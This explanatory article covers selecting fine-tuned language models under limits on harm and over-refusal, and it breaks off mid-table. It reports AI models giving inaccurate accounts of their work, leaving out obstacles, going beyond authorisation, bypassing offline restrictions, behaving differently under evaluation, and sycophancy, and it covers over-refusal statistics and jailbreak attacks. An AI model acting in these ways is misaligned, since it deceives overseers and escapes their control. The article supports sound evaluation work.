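# Choosing among fine-tuned language models under safety and helpfulness limits

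## What does it mean to choose a model under safety and helpfulness limits?

Fine-tuning means further training a language model, which has already learned from a very large body of text, on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job or behaves in a particular way. A hospital might fine-tune a model to sort patient records, and a software company might fine-tune one to answer questions about its product. The extra training also changes how the model handles dangerous requests, sometimes by design and sometimes as a side effect.

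Developers who fine-tune a language model usually end up with several slightly different versions, called candidates, and have to decide which one users will get. A good candidate does its job well, gives no help with harmful requests and does not refuse harmless ones, but the candidate that does best on one of these measures often does worse on another. One way to choose is to set limits in advance on how much harm and how much needless refusal is tolerable, discard every candidate that exceeds either limit, and keep the most useful of the rest.

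### How one project produces dozens of candidates

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Before training, they also set hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples each step uses), and the number of passes through the data. A training seed fixes the random choices, such as the order of the examples. Changing the seed or any hyperparameter changes the final weights.

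Storage used to keep the number of versions down, since every full copy of a large model fills hundreds of gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the remedy that has since become standard, low-rank adaptation. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W untouched and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide matrix with r rows. Training changes only A and B, which together form an adapter. The number r, called the rank, can be very small. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing the original model and a hundred adapters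 takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes experiments in which LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind only when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. But the match depended on a well-chosen learning rate, roughly ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared plain LoRA with nine refined versions and found that all ten achieved best results within 1–2% of each other when each used its own best learning rate. Because that rate isn't known beforehand, Thinking Machines Lab's developer tutorial *SL Hyperparameters* recommends a sweep, which means training one model for each combination of learning rate and rank and comparing the results.

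Fine-tuning can quickly produce many versions of a model. *TrialJev* (2026) fine-tuned models to screen patients for clinical trials, using rank-16 adapters and runs of 1,746 steps. It checked the larger models on held-out data every 200 steps and repeated its runs at one model size with three seeds. A developer who saved a checkpoint at each check would have eight from one run and 24 from three seeds. Trying four learning rates and two ranks would bring the total to 192, before any merging (averaging the weights of several models to make a new one). In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models just to choose three hyperparameters.

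*TrialJev* kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples, the one whose predicted probabilities best fitted the right answers. That is sensible for a scoring task, but it doesn't show whether a chat model will explain how to pick a neighbour's lock. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted models that refuse both unanswerable and harmful questions. They compared two orders of training by testing the models on general knowledge, mathematics, question answering and safety. Models given safety training first refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost much of their general ability, so they kept the reverse order.

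### Harm, over-refusal and helpfulness

The harm rate is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful response. To estimate it, a developer sends the model a set of harmful requests and has a judge label each response. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used two language models as judges and three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. They define the harm rate as the probability that a model responds unsafely to a harmful prompt. The over-refusal rate is the probability that it refuses a harmless prompt. Because the two rates come from different sets of prompts, a developer cannot calculate one from the other.

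Over-refusal is easiest to see in borderline requests. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for this failure, gives the example of a small-shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. The question has a safe and useful answer, so refusing it is an error.

What counts as a refusal is partly a matter of convention, so a 2% limit on refusals depends on the labelling scheme. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. *FalseReject* (2025) adds a middle label, safe partial compliance, for responses that avoid the harmful content and still engage with the question, and it counts these as successes on both harmful and harmless prompts.

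The helpfulness score measures whatever the developer wants more of, such as accuracy on the task or the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model's answer to another model's.

A low harm rate alone is easy to achieve. A program that answers every message with "I cannot help with that" has a harm rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) called such a model "maximally safe, but not helpful in the slightest" and therefore tracked false refusals as well as violations. Fine-tuning can produce a milder version of this problem. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,400 safety examples alone, its unsafe rate averaged 2.1% across their safety benchmarks, but it refused an average of 56.5% of the harmless prompts in their over-refusal benchmarks.

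Frequent refusal does not reliably make a model safe. Among the 21 open-weight models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of toxic ones, while the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.16%. Across all the models they tested, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). But *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal across 32 frontier systems, which would be a strong trade-off.

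The disagreement may arise from which models one compares. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports almost no correlation between violations and over-refusal across 72 models, but a correlation of −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. Candidates from one fine-tuning project are more closely related than the models in either family. Seven models per family is limited evidence, but it suggests that a developer should expect a trade-off among candidates even though the full set of 72 shows little of one.

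### The problem in symbols

Let C be the set of candidates. For a candidate c, write h(c) for its helpfulness score, harm(c) for its harm rate and over(c) for its over-refusal rate. The developer picks two limits, α for harm and β for over-refusal, and then solves:

maximise h(c) over all c in C
subject to harm(c) ≤ α and over(c) ≤ β

A candidate that meets both limits is feasible. If the list of candidates is finite, a developer can simply remove the infeasible ones and choose the one with the highest h from the rest. Knowing the three numbers is harder, because the developer can only estimate them from a limited set of prompts, and those estimates have random error.

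Engineers have used this form for decades. They call it the ε-constraint method, which *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits to Haimes and colleagues in 1971. The method optimises one objective and turns all the others into limits. It can also be used in training, as in *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which maximises helpfulness while bounding the probability of refusal on each prompt.

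Sometimes no candidate meets every limit. Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, list this as the main practical danger of the method, since a bound set too tight leaves a problem with no solution. For a safety decision, it looks more like an advantage, because it prevents a bad model from being chosen merely for being better than the other candidates. The developer should instead train more candidates or openly revise a limit.

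A fairer complaint is that a limit only separates candidates that pass from those that fail. With α at 2%, candidates with harm rates of 0.1%, 1.9% and 2.0% all pass and count equally, while one at 2.1% fails. A developer who values harm rates far below the limit has to lower it.

### Why not a weighted sum, or the Pareto front?

The obvious alternative is to roll everything into one score, for instance

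S(c) = h(c) − λ·harm(c) − μ·over(c)

and take the candidate with the highest S. The weights λ and μ state how many points of helpfulness one percentage point of harm or over-refusal is worth. The table below is invented. It uses limits of 2% for harm and 5% for over-refusal, and weights of λ = 2 and μ = 1.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harm rate | Over-refusal rate | Feasible? | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
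| A | 71 | 1.5% | 4.0% | yes | 64.0 |
| B | 78 | 4.0% | 3.0% | no | 67.0 |
| C | 74 | 1.0% | 9.0% | no | 63.0 |
| D | 68 | 0.5% | 4.5% | yes | 62.5 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0.0% | 100.0% | no | −100.0 |

B has the highest weighted sum, even though its harm rate is twice the limit, because its seven extra points of helpfulness outweigh 2.5 points of harm at the chosen weight, λ. Only A and D meet the limits, and A is the more helpful of the two. A has the highest weighted sum only when λ is between 3.2 and 3.5. B wins below that range, and D wins above it. The range depends on which candidates are in the table, so a weight that worked for one batch of models may fail on the next.

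Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty weight in training sets a rate of exchange between the objective and the constraint, but does not set the level the constraint reaches. They add that finding an acceptable weight takes trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. Trial and error is much less of a problem in selection, where the models and scores already exist and trying a new weight means changing one line in a spreadsheet, but the weight still does not set the level of the constraint.

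A weighted sum also cannot select some models that a limit can. Suppose three candidates have harm rates of 0%, 2% and 4% and helpfulness scores of 60, 66 and 80. Under a 2% harm limit, the second is chosen because it is the most helpful model allowed. For a weighted sum to choose it, the weight on harm, λ, would have to be both below 3 to beat the first and above 7 to beat the third, which is impossible. In general, weighted sums cannot reach some of the best available trade-offs when those trade-offs do not form a convex curve (*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives*, 2023).

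Weighted sums are simple, and they still rank candidates when none meets the limits. But Jakob and Blume, who favour an extended version of the method, concede that experts in a field probably find it easier to name a bound on a familiar quantity than an abstract weight. A hospital or a regulator can discuss a limit of two harmful answers in a hundred, but not a weight of λ = 3.3.

A developer can also keep the measures separate and look at the Pareto front, which excludes any candidate that another candidate matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. In the invented table, all five rows are on the front, including the model that always refuses, because no other model has a harm rate of zero. The developer still has to choose from the front, and limits are one way to do that.

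### Fifteen mixes of training data

In a real example, Li and colleagues wanted a small dataset that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound alarming. They had to decide how many safety examples and how many over-refusal examples to include. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and fine-tuned all of its weights (without LoRA) on fifteen mixes, holding the other settings fixed. They then tested each candidate on 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. A safety classifier judged the responses to the harmful prompts, and a language model judged the responses to the harmless ones. Each cell gives the unsafe rate, then the over-refusal rate.

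| Safety examples | 600 over-refusal examples | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.90% / 3.20% | 1.95% / 2.00% | 1.55% / 2.20% | 1.60% / 1.20% | 1.50% / 1.00% |
| 1,200 | 1.45% / 4.00% | 1.45% / 2.80% | 1.10% / 2.80% | 1.10% / 1.40% | 1.20% / 1.80% |
| 1,400 | 1.15% / 5.00% | 1.10% / 2.40% | 1.10% / 4.20% | 1.10% / 2.00% | 1.05% / 1.60% |

In every column, going from 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples lowers the unsafe rate and raises over-refusal. The over-refusal examples are also worth including. With 1,200 safety examples alone, the model gave 17 unsafe responses and refused 60 of the 500 harmless prompts. Adding 1,200 over-refusal examples reduced the refusals to 7 but raised the unsafe responses to 22.

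With illustrative limits of 1.2% for unsafe responses and 1.5% for over-refusal, eight mixes meet the first limit and three meet the second, but only the 1,200/1,200 mix meets both. Li and colleagues stated no limits but chose the same mix because it was balanced and used fairly little data.

If the developer loosens the harm limit to 2%, all fifteen mixes pass. If she then wants the lowest over-refusal rate, her choice changes to the mix of 1,000 safety and 1,400 over-refusal examples, at 1.0%, even though the models are the same. The 1,000/1,400, 1,200/1,200 and 1,400/1,400 mixes make up the Pareto front for the two rates, and each becomes the best choice in turn as the harm limit moves between 1.05% and 1.5%. Adding the two percentages doesn't separate 1,200/1,200 from 1,000/1,400, since both total 2.50. If over-refusal gets slightly more weight than harm, 1,000/1,400 has the lowest total,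 but it breaks the 1.2% harm limit.

The percentages are less reliable than they look because they are based on small counts. On 500 prompts, an over-refusal limit of 1.5% allows at most seven refusals. The 1,200/1,200 mix had exactly seven, along with 22 unsafe responses where the harm limit allows 24. One more refusal would have raised its rate to 1.6% and left no feasible candidate. The 1,400/1,400 mix had eight refusals and 21 unsafe responses. With one fewer refusal, it would have been feasible, matching the 1,200/1,200 mix on refusals with one fewer unsafe response. A different sample of prompts or a second training run could easily change a count by one.

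The table also lacks a column for helpfulness. Li and colleagues tested general ability only after they had settled the mix, and on a different starting model. On that model, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 83.8% on a test of school mathematics and rose slightly on a set of science questions. When only one mix is feasible, the missing column doesn't matter because there is nothing to rank. Under the 2% harm limit and the 1.5% over-refusal limit, three mixes are feasible, and solving the formal problem requires helpfulness scores that nobody measured.

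## Where do the limits come from, and how do developers apply them?

The limits in the last example were invented for illustration. A developer with real users can choose the limits directly, or she can use the measured rates of an existing model as her standard.

### Fixed limits and comparisons with another model

An absolute limit is a number that does not depend on any other model, such as harm(c) ≤ 2%. A relative limit compares the candidate c with a reference model r:

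harm(c) ≤ harm(r) + δ

Here δ is how much worsening the developer will accept. Setting δ to 0 gives the familiar requirement that the new model be no worse than the old one. But "the old one" can mean the starting model, which was fine-tuned to produce the new one, or the released model, which people are using now. These may be the same model when a company updates its own chatbot, but they differ when a hospital fine-tunes a newly published model to replace last year's system.

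Suppose the hospital's starting model has a harm rate of 0.5% and last year's system has a rate of 3%. A candidate with a rate of 1.5% meets an absolute limit of 2% and improves on last year's system, but its rate is three times the starting model's. A candidate with a rate of 2.5% also improves on last year's system, but it exceeds both the absolute limit and the starting model's rate.

With only an absolute limit, the hospital could lose much of its starting model's safety training without noticing, as long as the rate stayed under 2%. A limit relative to the starting model catches that loss, but it is only as strict as the starting model is safe. In the example with fifteen data mixes, Li and colleagues began with a model that had no safety training. Requiring the fine-tuned model to be no worse than that one would have been a very weak limit on harm. For over-refusal, the same requirement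 would probably have been nearly impossible to meet, because a model that has never learned to refuse rarely refuses anything.

Setting limits relative to the released model protects users from a product that gets worse, but it also lets existing faults persist, and any allowance for extra harm adds up over successive updates. A developer who accepts one extra percentage point of harm at each update can go from 1% to 6% in five updates without breaking the limit. With no allowance, a candidate exactly as safe as the released model will fail by chance on nearly half of all prompt samples.

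Relative limits can be less sensitive to judge error than absolute limits. If both models answer the same prompts and the same judge labels the answers, a judge that is too strict raises both models' rates, so part of the error cancels out in the comparison.

### What OpenAI publishes about its checks

OpenAI has been clearer in public about which checks can block a release than about what score would block it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed ChatGPT updates at the time. Staff ran test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts talked to the model, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one in real use. Separate safety evaluations, mostly about malicious users seeking direct help with harm, could block a launch. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception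 more to track progress than to block launches.

The safety evaluations worked as limits, and the other checks informed a judgement of usefulness. This is an inference, because OpenAI describes no formula and gives no number for the "safety bar" it mentions.

OpenAI's later documents often compare a new model with an old one. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI presents the figures as evidence of improvement and does not name a rate that would have prevented Astra's release. It used regression testing for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. It tried the attacks found in earlier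 testing periods on the new model to make sure they failed.

"No worse than the last model" is also ambiguous when there are many measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on challenging prompts, jailbreaks, hallucinations, obeying restrictions and deceiving users, among others. A model can easily improve on most of these and get worse on one. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the version of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in November 2026 did better than GPT-6 Sol on harmful inputs that combine text and images, except for a small drop in the extremism category. The new version also refused slightly more legitimate requests in tests with difficult prompts. Geekweek gives no figure for either loss. A rule requiring equal or better scores on every measure would have blocked this release, so OpenAI evidently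 accepts some losses in exchange for gains.

In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards cause friction for harmless users and says that it starts conservatively and improves them with experience of real use. Meta tracked false refusals alongside violations for Llama 3, whereas OpenAI's wording suggests that it puts safeguards in place first and reduces over-refusal after release. OpenAI does not say how much friction would be too much.

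### GPT-4o, April 2025: launched and withdrawn

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to tell users what pleases them. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of its review process a week after the launch.

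The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One of the changes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

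Before launch, the offline test results generally looked fine, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. It had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores based only on the testers' impressions, and it chose to launch.

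The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

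A developer who selected models under limits on harm and over-refusal would quite possibly have made the same mistake. The update had passed the safety checks, and nobody was measuring the behaviour that needed a limit. The helpfulness score was also compromised, because OpenAI relied on user approval both to help train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their approval makes the model more flattering and also raises its score, so the score can't reveal the problem.

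OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is rough proxies or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. This limit has no numerical threshold, so different reviewers could draw the line in different places. It might have stopped the April update, but only if someone had decided that "slightly off" was bad enough. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, which at least makes a numerical limit on sycophancy possible.

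### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026: held back

Seventeen months later, OpenAI had another model with real improvements and worrying behaviour, and this time the company did not launch it. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product, in October 2026, but OpenAI said on 28 September that it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

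Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the explanation to the *Wall Street Journal*. The model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in some tests it carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint presents this as a choice between persistence and staying within bounds. The persistence and the overstepping could well be connected, since a model that keeps going when the work gets hard has more chances to go too far.

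Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work. This suggests a fixed limit, but the published evidence only compares the model with earlier ones. Rai reports more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes a decline from prior versions on key safety metrics. None of these accounts gives a rate or a threshold. If OpenAI required the model to do no worse than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0% on a test of overreach, a single lapse on that test would have broken the limit. No account reports that this test decided the outcome.

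OpenAI was under other pressures too. A week earlier, an agent in a training run had bypassed the restrictions meant to keep it offline, and OpenAI had paused much of the work on its most capable models. The company said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also faced a lawsuit and a Senate hearing. Any of this could have made a cautious decision easier, but the stated reason was the test results.

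Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model for further reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same line. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

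In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes the system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly over honest reporting. The new models may have passed because leaving out an obstacle is a lesser fault than misstating an action, because the new rate was low enough, or because the limit had changed. Without a published number, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

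thezvi also raises an objection to relative limits in general. If tests become more misleading as models improve, and the work gets harder, then a model that only matches its predecessor's score has lost ground. The GPT-6.2 card gives some support for this. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and a model that behaves better under test than in use can meet a "no worse" limit while being worse.

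### When no candidate is feasible

The usual response is to train more candidates with different data or settings, but a narrower repair is sometimes enough. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Such a repair can cause more needless refusals and bring the model to its limit on those. Stricter boundaries might explain the extra needless refusals in the ChatGPT version, although that is a separate model and Geekweek does not make the connection.

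A developer can also restrict who uses the model, or for what. This can reduce harm, because the harm in an answer often depends on who asked. A thief could use instructions for breaking into a server to steal data, while a security team might routinely use them to test its own machines. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said that access to its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities would begin with a group of testers and widen later to more people doing defensive work. It also trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk. Each group of users effectively gets its own limits, so a candidate that is infeasible for the public may be feasible for a few hundred vetted specialists. The developer must then identify its users correctly.

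Filters around the model can have a similar effect. OpenAI served two of its GPT-5.6 models with classifiers that check the output as the model writes it and can stop an unsafe answer. A developer who relies on such filters should test them together with the model, since users will get the combined system. The developer should also count any harmless request that the filters block as a refusal.

Relaxing a limit takes less work than any of these, and it is sometimes the right choice. In the data-mix example, raising the over-refusal limit from 1.5% to 1.6% would have admitted a second model. Few people could explain why the limit should be 1.5% rather than 1.6%. But a developer who revises the limit after seeing the scores can always find a number that admits her favourite model. She can guard against this by deciding beforehand which limit she may relax, and by how much.

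If a developer releases nothing, people usually keep using the old model, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra and, after a few days of problems, with GPT-4o. This is a good default if the old model meets the current limits. Developers should check that it does, because a limit tightened since the last release may rule out the model already in use.

### A written rule with a fallback

A developer can settle much of this in advance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, give an unusually explicit rule for choosing a checkpoint. Their models control simulated robots, taking in camera images and a written instruction and producing arm movements. The researchers fine-tuned each model to stop performing one prohibited task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, while keeping its skill at the permitted ones. The rule combines an absolute limit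 with a relative one:

1. A checkpoint qualifies if it completes the prohibited task in at most 10% of calibration trials and its success on permitted tasks falls by no more than ten percentage points from the original model's. Choose the qualifying checkpoint with the highest success on permitted tasks. In a tie, take the earlier one.
2. If none qualifies, apply the same ranking to the checkpoints that meet the 10% limit.
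3. If none meets the 10% limit either, choose the checkpoint that completes the prohibited task least often, and use the same ranking to break ties.

The relative limit on usefulness is relaxed first, and the limit on prohibited behaviour is relaxed only when every checkpoint breaks it. Liu and colleagues ran the final tests on separate trials after choosing a checkpoint.

Their published results illustrate all three steps. The table covers three training methods on tasks in which the robot puts groceries in a basket. SAFI, the researchers' own method, teaches the robot to hold still. Refusal FT teaches it to return to its home position, and NPO-RT penalises the prohibited movements while the model practises the permitted ones. The original model succeeded in 94.2% of permitted trials, so the relative limit is 84.2%.

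| Method | Training updates | Prohibited task completed | Permitted tasks completed | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFI | 100 | 96.0% | 89.2% | fails the 10% limit |
| SAFI | 200 | 0.3% | 86.7% | qualifies |
| SAFI | 300 | 1.0% | 93.6% | qualifies, chosen at step 1 |
| Refusal FT | 100 | 0.7% | 27.5% | fails the relative limit |
| Refusal FT | 200 | 1.3% | 64.2% | fails the relative limit |
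| Refusal FT | 300 | 1.4% | 74.7% | chosen at step 2 |
| NPO-RT | 100 | 83.3% | 91.9% | fails the 10% limit |
| NPO-RT | 200 | 47.7% | 91.9% | fails the 10% limit |
| NPO-RT | 300 | 20.0% | 95.3% | chosen at step 3 |

These are averages over four prohibited tasks, from trials in which the fine-tuned model took over from the original partway through. Liu and colleagues applied the rule to each task separately, using trials that ran from the beginning. SAFI had a qualifying checkpoint for all four tasks, while Refusal FT needed step 2 for three of them. The chosen SAFI checkpoints kept 93.1% success on permitted tasks, compared with 77.2% for Refusal FT.

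A developer would have to change this rule before using it for a release. Step 2 sets no minimum performance on the permitted tasks. Another method in the study, gradient ascent, trained the model to get worse at the prohibited task, and every sampled checkpoint failed at all the permitted tasks too. Step 2 would still choose one of them. Step 3 always selects a model, even one that breaks the 10% limit twice over. That suits researchers, who need an entry for each method they compare, but a developer should replace step 3 with a decision to release nothing.

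The choice of trials matters as much as the numerical limits. When trials ran from the beginning, the selected NPO-RT models never completed the prohibited grocery tasks and kept 92.8% success on the permitted ones, well inside both limits. When they took over partway through, they completed the prohibited task 17.3% of the time. As with GPT-4o, the selection rule also left a fault unmeasured, because neither limit covers what happens to the object in the robot's grip. After taking over midway through the wine-bottle task, the Refusal FT model never put the bottle on the rack, but 65% of the trials ended in a physical incident such as a drop.

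The calibration sample was also small. With ten trials for each prohibited task, a 10% limit allows one completion, and a model with a true completion rate of 20% would pass more than a third of the time.

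## How far does a safety score depend on the run, the judge and the benchmark?

A limit such as 2% applies to a candidate's true harm rate, the rate over all the harmful requests users might send. A developer sees only a measured rate, which can differ from the true one for several reasons. The test contains only some of the possible prompts. The model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The judge mislabels some responses. The benchmark, the published collection of prompts used in the test, covers some kinds of harm and leaves out others. And if the developer trains the model again with a new seed, the true rate itself can change.

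A longer test reduces the errors that come from the choice of prompts and from random decoding. It doesn't remove the errors that come from a judge's mistakes or a benchmark's gaps, because these tend to bias the score in the same direction.

### The standard error of a measured rate

Suppose a developer draws n prompts at random from a much larger pool and collects one response to each, and the judge labels a share p of the responses harmful. The typical distance between this measured rate and the rate over the whole pool is the binomial standard error:

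SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The measured rate falls within two standard errors of the pool's rate about 95% of the time, unless the count of harmful responses is very small. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Harm rate | 100 prompts | 440 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Only one of the fifteen data mixes was feasible, and it met its over-refusal limit by 0.1 points. The standard error of that rate was about 0.5 points, so the test could not show whether the true rate was within the limit. Halving the standard error would take four times as many prompts.

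The formula assumes that the prompts are unrelated. Many benchmarks group prompts into categories, and a model that writes one fake news story on request will probably write others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out a clustered standard error for such cases. With ten prompts per category and a correlation of 0.2 between responses in the same category, the clustered error is about 1.7 times the one the formula gives. The larger figure is the right one for a developer who wants to generalise to kinds of harm outside the benchmark's categories.

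Comparisons between candidates can be more precise than either score alone, because the candidates usually answer the same prompts. Suppose one candidate refuses seven of 500 harmless prompts, another refuses eight, and six of the refused prompts are the same. If the developer treats these as two separate tests, the standard error of the difference is 0.77 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each prompt. The candidates differ on only three prompts, so the standard error falls to 0.35 points. Their refusal rates differ by 0.2 points, which is too little to distinguish them even with a paired comparison.

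### Repeating the test on the same prompts

Researchers often run a test several times and report the spread of the scores. That spread is usually smaller than the binomial standard error, and readers can easily mistake it for the total uncertainty.

If a model always answers 50 of a test's 100 prompts harmfully and always refuses the other 50, every run gives exactly 50%, so the spread between runs is zero. The binomial standard error is 5 points, which is the right figure for estimating how the model would do on other prompts, because another 100 could easily include 45 or 56 that it would answer harmfully.

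In general, let pᵢ be the probability that the model responds harmfully to prompt i. The variance of a single response to a randomly drawn prompt has two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across prompts + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first part the data variance and the second the prediction variance. If the developer collects K responses to each of N prompts, the standard error becomes:

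SE = √( (data variance + prediction variance / K) / N )

Repeated runs on fixed prompts differ only through the prediction variance. They contain no information about the data variance, however many there are.

A hypothetical model always responds harmfully to 2% of prompts, responds harmfully half the time to another 8%, and never responds harmfully to the remaining 90%. Its true harm rate is 6%.

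| Test | Responses collected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, once each | 500 | 1.06 points |
| 500 prompts, five times each | 2,500 | 0.90 points |
| 2,500 prompts, once each | 2,500 | 0.47 points |

Scores from reruns of the first test would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.63 points. For the same number of responses, adding new prompts reduces the error much more than repeating old ones, provided the developer can find enough good new prompts.

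Real measurements show the same pattern. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) made models refuse more reliably by scaling up the weights of the components involved in refusal. To check that the gains were not due to chance, they repeated a jailbreak test with five generation seeds, which fix the random choices in decoding, not training. Each run used 100 harmful prompts with suffixes from GCG, an attack that searches for text that gets past a model's refusals. The table shows results for the unedited models, with the last column calculated from the formula.

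| Model | Mean safety rate | Standard deviation over five runs | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 80.2% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 | 55.8% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Mistral | 44.8% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Guanaco | 13.0% | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 29.4% | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 | 55.6% | 2.7 | 5.0 |

All six standard deviations are below the binomial figure, although five runs give only a rough estimate. Elsewhere in the same study, the unedited Llama 3 has single-run safety rates of 72%, 75%, 81% and 84% under GCG. Chu and colleagues say that variation between seeds is enough to explain such small discrepancies. But 72% is almost three standard deviations below the five-run mean, so something else probably contributed, perhaps a different set of suffixes. The scaling raised Llama 3's five-run mean to 99.4%, a gain too large for this noise to explain.

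### How often a model changes its mind

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable word, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using five generation seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. A prompt "flips" if its five responses at one temperature do not all get the same label.

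| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
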